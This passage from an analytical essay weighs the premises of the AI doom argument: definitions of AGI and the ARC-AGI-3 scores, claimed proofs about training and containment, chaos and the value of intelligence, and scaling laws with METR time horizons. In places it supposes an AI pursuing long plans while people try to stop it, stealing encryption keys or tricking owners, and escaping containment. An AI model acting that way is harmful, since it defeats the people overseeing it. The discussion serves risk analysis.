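If a person needs 10 actions and the model needs 100, the model gets 1 percent for that level. Later levels count for more, and credit for beating the human is capped. The score also depends on which human is the baseline. At launch it was the second-best of ten players, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.25 percent. The revised paper of April 2026 uses a player nearer the middle and gives the same model 0.5 percent. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester would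 score about 48 percent on the easier public games.

GPT-6 Astra got its two scores on the same hidden games but with different harnesses, the software that passes messages between the model and the game. The standard harness carried forward only the notes Astra wrote. The provider's harness also kept Astra's private reasoning from one move to the next, and summarised the history when it grew too long.

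A person who forgot their reasoning after every move would also play badly. OpenAI had found the same effect in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, whose score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent when it could keep its reasoning and have its history summarised. Memory mattered more than reasoning effort for Astra, which scored 96.7 percent in the provider's harness with its reasoning setting at "none", far above its best result in the standard harness.

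The 62.7 percent score is comparable with other models' official scores because they were all tested under the same conditions. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent, which came from the standard harness. The 99.9 percent score better reflects what Astra can do in practice, since OpenAI's products keep reasoning and summarise long histories. Chollet accepts such settings if they are available to every customer and were not developed for the test, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. The 99.9 percent score matters more for the doom argument, because nobody would deliberately limit a dangerous system's memory.

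Running in the provider's harness at its highest reasoning setting, Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96 percent of levels. On Chollet's definition this looks like human-level learning, at least in these games. But the score doesn't account for the money spent or the enormous quantity of data on which OpenAI trained the model beforehand. The 99.9 percent run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 each, while the foundation paid its human testers about $13 per attempt. ARC Prize calls the result a major milestone but is "not claiming that it is AGI", because its games have fixed rules and definite endings, which the real world often lacks.

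### Ten abilities from human psychology

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) starts from human intelligence tests and defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Its unusual list of signatories includes Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark, who have warned of extinction, and Gary Marcus, a persistent critic of claims about language models.

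For more than a century, psychologists have given people batteries of tests and studied which scores rise and fall together. The Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory sorts the results into broad abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues adapted ten of these abilities for machines and gave each a maximum of 10 percentage points, so a total score of 100 percent means AGI.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
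|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning on new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The definition is concrete enough that sceptics and believers can check a system against the same list. The zeros for storing memories are more informative than the total scores. GPT-5 could use what it had learned in training, but it could not keep learning from its work as a new employee does. A system with this gap could still score 90 percent by getting full marks on everything else, though that score might overstate how well it could do a colleague's job. The equal weights are a convention, much as Legg and Hutter's weights were, but readers can see these weights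 and try others.

These scores are old by the standards of the field. The 57 percent score is for a model from August 2025, and no one has repeated the assessment to cover GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) still uses the original table.

Adding up ten abilities would make more sense if they had something in common, as human abilities do. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on the others, and psychologists call the shared component *g*, for general intelligence. Researchers have looked for the same pattern in AI models. David Ilić and Gilles Gignac analysed 591 language models in 2024 and found a strong common factor. Ryan Burnell and colleagues studied 29 models on 27 tasks in 2023 and found that three factors (reasoning, comprehension and basic language modelling) explained the results better than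 one.

A common factor among models may appear because larger models trained on more data tend to be better at most things. Ilić and Gignac did find that the factor rose with model size. Similarly, if you tested children aged 5 to 15 as one group, nearly all their scores would rise and fall together, mainly because the older ones have learned more. Ilić and Gignac left open whether they had measured intelligence or achievement. Their result is evidence that skills improve together as developers build bigger models, but it does not establish that one underlying ability produces them all.

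### Whether the doom argument needs a definition

Some critics would drop the term "AGI" altogether. Milton Mueller, who studies internet governance, calls AGI a myth. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) argues that AGI is a bad target for researchers. The paper lists six traps, including an "illusion of consensus" in which people who share the word may assume they share an aim. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues want researchers to name specific goals instead and to involve more disciplines and communities in choosing them.

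The definitions above support the claim by Blili-Hamelin and colleagues that consensus about AGI is an illusion. GPT-6 Astra learns ARC's games in fewer moves than most people, which counts heavily under Chollet's definition. Under the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues, the same feat would earn some of the marks for reasoning and none for memory. Two people could therefore disagree over whether a system was AGI while both used the term correctly. But Blili-Hamelin and colleagues are arguing about what researchers should aim for. A badly chosen goal may still be achievable, and a company could build the same machine without ever using the word "AGI".

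Defenders of the doom argument can therefore drop the word "intelligence". They would say their argument needs a broadly competent system, one that can write software, run experiments, persuade people and carry out long plans. Researchers can test each of these abilities separately, for instance by measuring the longest tasks that a model can finish. They don't need a theory of intelligence to tell whether a machine does these things better than people do.

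This answer works against the charge of incoherence, because "better than the best human at most of the tasks on this list" has a clear meaning and a test could prove it false. It also strengthens the argument in one respect, since a machine could be dangerous without being general. An AI that was superb at biology and hacking might do terrible harm even if it failed at music.

A list of tasks is less useful for showing how close such a machine is, because it includes only what someone thought to put on it, and good results do not always carry over to other tasks. Early in 2026 the leading models were already useful programmers and could solve many of ARC's static puzzles, yet they scored below 1 percent when the foundation turned the puzzles into games. The later premises also depend on abilities that no short test covers, such as pursuing a plan for months while people try to stop it. Lacking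 one ability can make such a plan fail, so an average over many tasks could be a poor guide. The gap may not last, since six months later Astra had little trouble with the games that every model had failed in March.

The first premise is supported. It is coherent once someone lists the tasks, and the human brain is evidence that a physical system can do them all. Machines already match or beat people at many tasks that researchers can test, and the number is growing quickly. Extending this to most cognitive tasks is still an extrapolation, and the evidence is weakest for learning on the job. The premise would be much closer to settled if an AI spent a year in an ordinary office job and improved as much as a human colleague. If the best models kept failing new kinds of test for years instead of months, that would count against it.

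## Mathematical limits on what intelligence can do

Some claims about the future of AI come with a mathematical proof. One group of researchers says it has proved that engineers cannot produce a human-like mind by training it on data, which would undermine the first premise of the doom argument. Another says it has proved that nobody could contain a superintelligence, which would support the last premise. Both groups start from sound theorems about all possible problems or all possible programs, but run into trouble when they apply those theorems to the particular systems that people build.

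### The claim that nobody can train a human-like AI

The claim about training comes from van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who wants to build an AI from examples of human behaviour. Each example pairs a situation with something a person might do in it.

They give Dr. Ingenia better conditions than any real engineer has. The examples contain no errors or bias, she may use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet, and she knows that a suitable program exists. If the task is hopeless even for her, they reason, it must be hopeless for real companies. They also set a very low bar for success:

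probability that A(s) is in B_s ≥ |B_s| ÷ |B| + ε(n)

- A is the AI program, and s is a situation chosen at random.
- B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s is the set of behaviours that humans might show in situation s. The vertical bars mean "the number of".
- n is the length of the situation's description in bits.
- ε(n) is a small margin, which may shrink as situations get longer but not too fast.

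Suppose there are 100 possible behaviours and 5 of them are human-like in any given situation. Random guessing succeeds 5 percent of the time, and Dr. Ingenia's program has to do only slightly better. Her method needs only a non-negligible chance of finding such a program.

Van Rooij and colleagues' result, which they call the Ingenia Theorem, is that this task is intractable. A problem is tractable if the time needed to solve it grows no faster than some fixed power of n. With n = 100, a method that takes n³ steps needs a million steps, while one that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 10³⁰. At a billion steps per second, a computer would take about 40 trillion years to finish the second method.

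The proof relies on a puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. You receive strings of ones and zeros, each labeled 0 or 1, and a promise that either a short, fast program predicts every label correctly or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara showed in 2022 that telling these two cases apart is intractable.

Suppose Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning method. You could give it the strings as situations and the labels as human behaviour, then test the resulting program on new strings. If the program did better than a coin toss, the labels would have to follow a pattern. If it repeatedly did no better, they almost certainly would not follow one. The method would therefore quickly solve a puzzle that has no quick solution, so it cannot exist.

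Van Rooij and colleagues conclude from this that any AI built in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to resemble a human mind, or even one coherent part of it, such as language. They call existing systems "decoys".

### Guerzhoy's reply

The labels in Perfect-vs-Chance need not have anything to do with people, a flaw that Michael Guerzhoy, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, identified in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024). The proof assumes a method that can learn from any data a computer could efficiently generate, but Dr. Ingenia needs only one that can learn from human behaviour, which is full of structure. For example, people who play chess nearly always make legal moves. A method that exploited such regularities could imitate people well and still be useless at Perfect-vs-Chance.

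If the proof worked, it would also show that tasks machines can already learn are intractable. Every step goes through as before if "human behaviour" is replaced with "the correct labels for the photographs in ImageNet", a large collection of pictures. Yet neural networks were classifying those photographs successfully by 2012. The same argument would make it intractable to learn whether a picture is lighter or darker than medium grey.

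The theorem does establish that no fast method can learn every pattern that a fast program can produce. Computer scientists have known this in outline since the 1980s. It means that every fast method fails in at least one world, which may be very unlike ours, whereas the no-free-lunch theorem concerns the average over all possible worlds. Cryptographers depend on this result when they design functions whose output looks random to anyone without the key. Even this more modest result is conditional. Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, notes that such arguments rest on assumptions like P ≠ NP, the widely believed but unproven conjecture that some problems have answers that are quick to check but not quick to find.

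The proof's generous conditions make Dr. Ingenia's task easier in several ways, but they don't make the proof sound, because requiring her method to handle arbitrary data may make the task much harder. A defender might answer that human behaviour must contain some unlearnable patterns, since people can follow any procedure, including encryption. Guerzhoy doubts that people can run arbitrary procedures in their heads. When they use pen and paper, the written steps could be added to the training data and make learning easier. A machine could not predict a message encrypted with a secret key it has never seen, but neither could another person, so failing to predict it doesn't show a lack of intelligence.

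A proper repair would need a mathematical definition of human behaviour, which nobody has. It would also have to account for inductive bias, a learning method's built-in tendency to find some patterns more easily than others. Networks designed for images learn quickly from photographs because their bias suits photographs. The theorem doesn't rule out a bias that suits the whole of human thought, though perhaps nobody will find one. Guerzhoy adds that he has not proved the opposite claim either.

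Van Rooij and colleagues also tell anyone who thinks an AI is very human-like that "you are not testing it critically enough". Careful testing does often expose differences between machines and people. But if that reply were treated as a rule, it could be used to explain away any future system's success, and the claim would be unfalsifiable.

Even if the theorem did apply to human behaviour, much of the doom argument would be unaffected. An AI can be dangerous without resembling a person, just as a chess program can win without playing like one. Developers now train models partly by rewarding finished work, such as code that runs, whether or not a human would have written it that way.

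The paper's abstract claims more broadly that "creating" systems with human-level cognition is intractable. Guerzhoy answers that a physical process on Earth, evolution, has already created some. If the task were intractable for every physical process, then either P = NP or evolution succeeded through exponentially unlikely luck. This counts against the broader claim but doesn't affect the theorem, because evolution did not work from samples of human behaviour.

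### Whether anyone could contain a superintelligence

People who fear AI have also claimed more from a theorem than it proves. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can correctly decide, for every program and every input, whether that program will stop or run for ever. If such a checker existed, you could write a program that ran the checker on its own code and then did the opposite of what it predicted, so the prediction would be wrong. This is the halting problem, which computer scientists call undecidable because no method can solve every case.

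*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) applies the theorem to AI. It describes a program that runs a calculation and harms people only if the calculation stops. A checker that could always predict harm could therefore tell whether any calculation stops, which Turing proved impossible. The researchers then assume that a superintelligence could run any program, and conclude that nobody can compute whether it is safe to let it act. The *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* version came out in January 2021, and a press release went further with the headline *We wouldn't be able to control superintelligent machines*.

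The proof is valid, but it concerns a checker that must be right about every possible program. Some programs are easy to check, such as one that prints the date and stops. *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2014) notes that the halting theorem still allows a method that answers correctly for some inputs. An engineer can also let the checker return "unknown" and refuse to run any program that gets this result. That would block many harmless programs, but it would not allow a dangerous one to run.

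Alfonseca and colleagues used an example that has since weakened their case. They compared containing a superintelligence to the busy beaver problem, which asks how long very simple computers, called Turing machines, can run before they stop. At the time, about 40 machines with five internal states remained unresolved after decades of work. They reasoned that if people could not understand machines this simple, a superintelligence should be even harder to understand.

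In 2024 an online group of mostly amateur researchers finished working out which five-state Turing machines eventually stop. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) describes how they sorted 181,385,789 machines into those that stop and those that never do. They wrote checkers that each recognise particular kinds of behaviour. The earlier checkers in *Turing machines deciders, part I* (Blanchard, Deka and colleagues, 2025) worked the same way, returning "halt", "nonhalt" or "unknown". None of the checkers could classify the last thirteen machines, which needed proofs of their own. One of these behaves chaotically for more than 10⁵¹ steps before it settles into a loop. The group proved that the longest run of any five-state machine that stops is 47,176,870 steps, a result that the mathematician Allen Brady had predicted in 1990 would never be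 proved. A computer has verified the entire proof.

Programs can still be hard to check. Some machines with six states already lead to problems that look very hard. A machine with 25 states stops only if Goldbach's conjecture is false, and mathematicians have been trying to settle that conjecture since 1742. But people had to examine the machines to find out which ones were hard, because the halting theorem doesn't identify them.

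Alfonseca and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. They acknowledge that engineers can prove things about restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains. But they think a superintelligence would be useless under such restrictions because we would want it to tackle epidemics and poverty. That may be true, but it is a judgement about usefulness and does not follow from Turing's theorem. They also accept that people run billions of ordinary programs without formal guarantees. In an interview with Yuan (2021), Alfonseca asked whether it is possible to control a human being in all circumstances. It is not, but societies still restrain most dangerous people most of the time.

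The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge, which takes the dangers of AI seriously, was among those who rejected the stronger reading. In its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), CSER said that the argument does not rule out practical work on safety. That work still faces serious obstacles, because developers did not design today's large neural networks to be easy to check, and nobody has written a definition of "harm" precise enough for a proof. A superintelligence might well be impossible to contain, but if so, the reasons will lie in its design and in human nature rather than in a mathematical limit.

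### Hard problems and chaos

Some mathematical limits would apply even to a superintelligence. A delivery driver with a depot and 19 stops can choose among about 6 × 10¹⁶ round trips, and each extra stop multiplies that number. Nobody knows a method that quickly finds the shortest trip in every case. If P ≠ NP, no such method exists, so a superintelligence couldn't find one either.

This limit is less restrictive than it sounds because it concerns finding a perfect answer in the worst case. A driver loses little by taking a route 2 percent longer than the shortest one. In the 1970s Nicos Christofides found a fast method for ordinary distances that never gives a route more than 50 percent longer than the shortest, and in practice it usually does much better. Many planning and design problems are similar, so a superintelligence could be far better at them than we are without solving any perfectly.

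Encryption is different because a nearly correct key decrypts nothing. *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, observes that AI and other advances are bringing most of the benefits people expected from a proof that P = NP, while encryption remains unbroken. An AI trying to read an encrypted message would probably do better to steal the key or trick its owner, and the mathematics doesn't protect against either.

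Chaos also limits prediction, because a tiny error in measuring the present grows exponentially until the forecast is useless. Suppose errors double every two days. Making the measurements a thousand times more accurate would extend the forecast by only about 20 days, because the error would return to its original size after about ten doublings (2¹⁰ = 1,024). Another 20 days would require another thousandfold improvement.

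Weather is harder still to predict, because errors at small scales grow faster than errors at large ones. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that this could put a fixed limit on how far ahead forecasts can reach. In a simplified example, suppose that knowing the large weather systems lets you forecast four days ahead, and that each finer level of detail adds half as much time as the one before. The total is 4 + 2 + 1 + ½ and so on, which never reaches eight days however fine the measurements become. More intelligence would help a forecaster use the data better, but it couldn't extend the forecast past that limit.

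Chaos limits long-range forecasts, but a machine can often achieve its goals without them. You can't predict which way a broomstick balanced on your palm will fall, yet you can keep it upright by watching it and moving your hand. Some averages are also predictable when the details are not. Nobody can forecast the rain in London three months ahead, but July will almost certainly be warmer than January. So although no superintelligence could foresee everything, chaos doesn't rule out one that reacts faster and better than its opponents.

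### How much extra intelligence is worth

None of these limits is at the human level, so they don't rule out machines far more intelligent than us. How much power that intelligence would bring is a separate question. In the essay on the basic case for AI risk, Grace doubts that humans rule the planet because of individual cleverness. She compares Alice, a Stone Age genius, with Bob, an average person in modern America. Alice might spend all day trying to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks and electronics from across the world, mostly thanks to other people's discoveries and the banks, networks and trading systems that let strangers cooperate.

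If Grace is right, being smarter than any one person would not by itself make a machine stronger than humanity. It would face billions of people who hold nearly all the money, land and weapons, and who would have computer tools of their own. Intelligence is also limited by the resources available to it, so even the best chess program can't win with only a king.

But AI systems could share these advantages, since they learn from humanity's accumulated writing and can run as thousands of cooperating copies. Companies and governments might also give a machine control of plenty of resources from the start. Grace's argument is therefore stronger against the idea of a single brilliant machine that starts with nothing than against that of many AI systems already at work throughout the economy.

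Machines can overtake the best humans at particular tasks. In 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's leading Go players, by four games to one. The machine-learning researcher Gaël Varoquaux notes that from 2017 the best players began to learn previously unknown moves and strategies from an AI. People had studied Go for more than two thousand years and still had a great deal left to discover.

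AI has improved just as quickly at mathematics. FrontierMath is a collection of difficult problems that the research group Epoch AI assembled with professional mathematicians, and Tier 4 is its hardest level. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that the best AI scored about 5 percent when Tier 4 appeared in July 2025, and that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent in September 2026. Astra then solved the one problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning it can no longer distinguish between the best models.

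The two scores come from different sets of problems. Epoch's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) reports that an update fixed errors in 42 percent of all FrontierMath problems and cut Tier 4 from 50 problems to 43. This can't account for much of the rise. Even if 42 percent of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to answer correctly, a score of 5 percent would have been only about 9 percent of the answerable ones. But the problems had known answers, so a nearly perfect score is not direct evidence that a machine can go beyond what mathematicians already know. It does suggest broader skill than any one mathematician has, since few people could solve hard problems in so many specialities.

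A computer can tell who has won a game of Go and can check a numerical answer or a formal proof, which helps machines learn both Go and mathematics. AlphaGo Zero, a later version of DeepMind's Go program, played 4.9 million games against itself in three days and could learn from the result of every one. Nobody can repeat a war millions of times to learn from the results. A president who signs a treaty may not find out for twenty years whether it was wise, and will never see what would have happened otherwise. A simulated war could supply the missing experience, but a machine trained on it would also learn the simulation's mistakes.

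Politics and war also depend on facts that no one can work out by thinking alone. In Sarajevo in 1914, Archduke Franz Ferdinand's driver took a wrong turn and stopped near the man who then shot the archduke. No strategist in Vienna, however intelligent, could have deduced a month earlier that the driver would take that turn.

Still, parts of politics and war have results that can be checked. A machine could test versions of a political message on thousands of people and measure which changes the most minds, or practise breaking into copies of a computer network. It would only have to do better than human generals and politicians, who lack the same feedback. So success in mathematics is weak evidence about success in a struggle for power, but critics would also have to show that the ability doesn't transfer.

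Machines have repeatedly beaten the best human players at Go, so it is settled that human ability is not a ceiling for individual tasks such as this. The claim that machines could surpass humans at most cognitive tasks at once is supported but not settled. No known law sets a limit at the human level, and evolution is unlikely to have stopped exactly at the maximum, because human brains run on little energy and have to fit inside a skull. But nobody has yet built a machine that far exceeds the best humans at nearly everything.

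The claim that far greater intelligence brings overwhelming power is contested. People who fear AI cite human dominance over chimpanzees as evidence, while Grace attributes much of that dominance to shared knowledge and cooperation. Results on Go and FrontierMath can't settle the dispute, because neither involves an opponent who can withhold resources or switch off the machine. Better evidence would come from long contests with incomplete information, in which the more intelligent side started with less money and fewer allies. If that side kept winning as its handicap grew, Grace's position would be much harder to defend.

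## Scaling laws and how far they can be extrapolated

Machines have beaten the best human players at Go, but that doesn't show when they might surpass people at most other tasks. Forecasters usually estimate such dates by extending a curve through past results. They rely mainly on scaling laws, which relate a model's error to its size, data and computing power, and on time horizons, which measure the length of the tasks that models can finish. Critics object that researchers understand deep learning too poorly to know whether the curve will continue.

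### The Chinchilla formula

Training a very large language model costs so much that a company can usually afford to do it only once, so engineers train many smaller models and extrapolate from them. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models at DeepMind and fitted a formula to their errors:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

- L is the loss, the average penalty for each token the model has to predict. A token is a word or part of a word.
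- N is the number of parameters, another name for the model's weights.
- D is the number of tokens in the training text.
- E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because nobody can always guess a writer's next word. Hoffmann and colleagues put it at 1.69.
- A/N^a is the extra loss from the model's limited size, with A = 406.4 and a = 0.34.
- B/D^b is the extra loss from limited training, with B = 410.7 and b = 0.28.

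For a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula gives:

L = 1.69 + 406.4/(7 × 10¹⁰)^0.34 + 410.7/(1.4 × 10¹²)^0.28 ≈ 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94

A loss of 1.94 means that the model typically gives the right token a probability of about one in seven.

Hoffmann and colleagues trained a model of this size, Chinchilla, to test their analysis. It used the same computing power as Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters but only 300 billion tokens of training text. The formula gives Gopher a slightly higher loss, 1.99, and Chinchilla did beat Gopher on a wide range of tests. The extrapolation worked, at least for a model about four times the size of the largest one in the fit.

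An earlier scaling law was less reliable. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues recommended that a company with ten times the computing power make its model 5.5 times larger and train it on 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues later found that both should grow by a factor of about 3.2. Kaplan's group had worked mostly with smaller models and had used the same training schedule for all of them. Companies that followed its advice built models that were too large for the amount of text they trained on.

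### Errors in the fit

The Chinchilla formula also needed correcting. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed 240 of the original data points from the positions and colours of dots in a published chart, and found that the published formula fitted them badly. One of the published uncertainty ranges was also implausibly narrow. Justifying it would have taken about 600,000 training runs, and DeepMind had probably done fewer than 500.

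One cause was rounding, and the other was that the DeepMind team had averaged the errors over the data points instead of summing them, which made its fitting program stop too early. The team confirmed this. Besiroglu and colleagues refitted the formula and got a floor, E, of 1.82 instead of 1.69. For Chinchilla, their version gives a loss of 1.97, close to the 1.94 from the published constants.

The two versions differ more at larger scales. For a model with a hundred times Chinchilla's parameters and a hundred times its text, the published constants give a loss of 1.75 and the corrected ones give 1.85. Under the corrected formula, no model could reach 1.75, because the lowest possible loss is higher than that. But the main practical advice still held. The faulty fit implied about 70 tokens of text per parameter, while the corrected one implies about 20, the ratio DeepMind had used for Chinchilla.

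Even without such mistakes, the data may not determine the curve. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, took four published sets of training runs and looked for curves that matched the data at least as well as the one from the standard method. They then extended those curves to 300 times the computing power of the largest run. Depending on the data set, the most pessimistic curve required between 14 and 146 times as much computing power as the most optimistic one to reach the same loss. A company that tripled its computing power every year would reach that loss two and a half to four and a half years later on the pessimistic curve. Some of the spread comes from poor fitting, but in an artificial example, two curves that were both within 1 percent of the best possible fit still differed by a factor of about 75.

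### Why the loss falls along a curve

Researchers found scaling laws by measurement, and no accepted theory yet explains them, though Hoffmann and colleagues had theoretical reasons for the shape of their formula. For simple networks with two layers, theory suggests an exponent of 0.5, so four times as many parameters would halve the loss due to limited size. With the exponent they measured, 0.34, halving that loss takes nearly eight times as many. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) warns that scaling laws lack the centuries of precise evidence behind physical laws, and that even their mathematical form may be an artefact of the fitting.

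Many theories attribute scaling laws to patterns in the training text, some of which are very common, such as "of" followed by "the", and others extremely rare. Suppose the k-th most common pattern appears in proportion to 1/k², and a model learns the common ones first. Once it has learned n patterns, the combined frequency of the rest is roughly proportional to 1/n, so a model that learns ten times as many has about a tenth of the error left. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) describes this kind of account as the mainstream view and sets out a newer one, in which general features of the networks determine the exponents regardless of the details of the text. Different data could make the loss fall more steeply if the mainstream view is right, but on the newer view it could lower the curve without changing its exponent. Which view is right therefore matters for extrapolating the curve several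 years ahead.

Another proposal, a geometric one, assumes that the data lie on a smooth surface that a larger network can trace more finely. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) objects that sequences of separate tokens have no obvious surface of this kind.

Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) write in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* that no earlier theory could predict the scaling exponents for any modern language model. Their own theory calculates the exponents from two measurable properties of text, which are how quickly the correlation between two tokens weakens with distance and how much easier the next token is to predict when more of the preceding text is known. The calculated exponents closely matched those of models they trained on simple stories and on Wikipedia text. This is progress, but the theory covers only the case where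 a shortage of data limits the model, and the models they trained were far smaller than today's best.

### Networks that can memorise anything

The theory has a deeper gap in explaining generalisation, a model's success on examples it has never seen. The traditional explanation was that a model with too little capacity to memorise its training examples has to learn the rule behind them. But modern networks often have more parameters than training examples, so they can easily memorise them all.

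*Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), by Zhang and colleagues, tested the explanation. They took standard networks for recognising pictures and replaced the correct labels in the training data with random ones, so that a picture of a dog might be labelled "aeroplane". The networks learned the random labels easily but did no better than chance on new pictures, since there was no rule to find. With the real labels, networks of the same size, trained in the same way, did well on new pictures. A lack of room to memorise therefore could not explain their success. The usual precautions against memorising didn't explain it either, because they sometimes helped but were neither necessary nor sufficient for doing well on new pictures.

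Six years later, *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) acknowledged great progress in understanding neural networks but still found no satisfactory explanation of why they generalise. Theorists can explain much about simplified networks, and they know that large ones can represent very complicated rules. But they can't yet use the design and training data of a frontier model (one of the most capable at a given time) to calculate how well it will handle an unfamiliar problem.

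The critics are therefore right that the forecasts go beyond what the theory supports, but that doesn't make the forecasts wrong. Engineers improved steam engines for more than a century before Sadi Carnot worked out, in 1824, the maximum possible efficiency of a heat engine. The lack of a theory also undermines confident predictions that AI is about to stop improving.

### Emergent abilities

Even with an exact forecast of a model's loss, we could not tell what the model would be able to do, because the loss is an average over every kind of text. Suppose one token in 100,000 is the answer to a multiplication problem, and the loss on those tokens drops from 5 to zero because the model has learned to multiply. The average loss falls by only 0.00005, which is too small to notice.

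*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. Researchers can't predict such an ability by extrapolating from the smaller models' scores, which is worrying if the ability is dangerous.

Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued in *Are emergent abilities of Large Language Models a mirage?* (2023) that much of the suddenness comes from how researchers score answers. Suppose an answer has ten digits and earns credit only if all ten are right. A model that gets each digit right half the time will score 0.1 percent. If it improves to 80 percent per digit, it will score 11 percent, and at 95 percent per digit it will score 60 percent. As the model steadily improves at individual digits, its score stays near zero for a long time and then rises sharply. Researchers could have predicted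 that rise by tracking the share of digits the model got right.

All-or-nothing scoring doesn't explain every sudden jump in ability. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues reported in 2024 that on some tasks models stayed at the level of guessing until their loss fell below a certain value, even when the researchers used a smoother score. All-or-nothing scoring is also appropriate for some of the harms people fear, since a hacker who completes nine of ten steps in a break-in hasn't gained access. Developers can get earlier warning by measuring each step separately, but they first have to know what the steps are.

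### METR's time horizons

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures abilities directly. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, gave 170 tasks, mostly in programming, to AI models, and timed skilled people on most of them. One of the shortest was to pick out a particular type of file from a list of four, which takes a person about three seconds. One of the longer ones was to speed up a program for testing share trades, which takes about eight hours. For each model they then fitted a curve:

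probability of success = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The function σ turns any number into a probability and turns zero into 50 percent. When t equals h, the logarithms cancel, so the horizon is the length of task that the model completes half the time. If a model has a horizon of one hour and succeeds at 80 percent of 12-minute tasks, the same curve gives it a 20 percent chance at a five-hour task. The horizon measures difficulty in human time, not how long the model works, and models usually finish much sooner than people.

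The horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in 2025. Kwa and colleagues calculated that it had doubled every 207 days, with a likely range of 166 to 240. METR (2026) expanded the set to 228 tasks and found a doubling time of 89 days for models released since 2024. By November 2026 the usual figure was about four months, as in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

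On its web page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable with the 228 tasks it uses. Only 31 of them take a person eight hours or more. To estimate the task length at which a model fails half the time, researchers need plenty of tasks both shorter and longer than that. A model that completes nearly everything leaves them with too few failures to tell whether its limit is slightly or far beyond the longest tasks.

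It is also unclear how closely task length tracks difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data and found that tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI models. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. They don't dispute the exponential growth, and when they estimated the models' abilities without converting them into human time, the rescaled results followed METR's almost exactly. But they see no reason to assume that the relation between human time and difficulty would stay the same for longer tasks.

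### What the trend gives for 2028

On 20 November 2026 METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which gives results from a new set of tests with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Faisal (2026), citing The Information, reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the doubling time is now about 3.6 months.

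If the horizon was 40 hours in November 2026, its value two years later depends heavily on the doubling time. In the table, a work month is 167 hours and a work year is 2,000. The last column is based on the assumption that the horizon for 80 percent success is a fifth as long, since Kwa and colleagues found it to be four to six times shorter.

| Doubling time | Growth in two years | Horizon at 50% success | Horizon at 80% success |
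|---|---|---|---|
| 207 days | 12 times | 460 hours (under 3 work months) | 92 hours |
| 4 months | 64 times | 2,560 hours (1.3 work years) | 510 hours |
| 3.6 months | 102 times | 4,060 hours (2 work years) | 810 hours |
| 89 days | 297 times | 11,900 hours (6 work years) | 2,400 hours |

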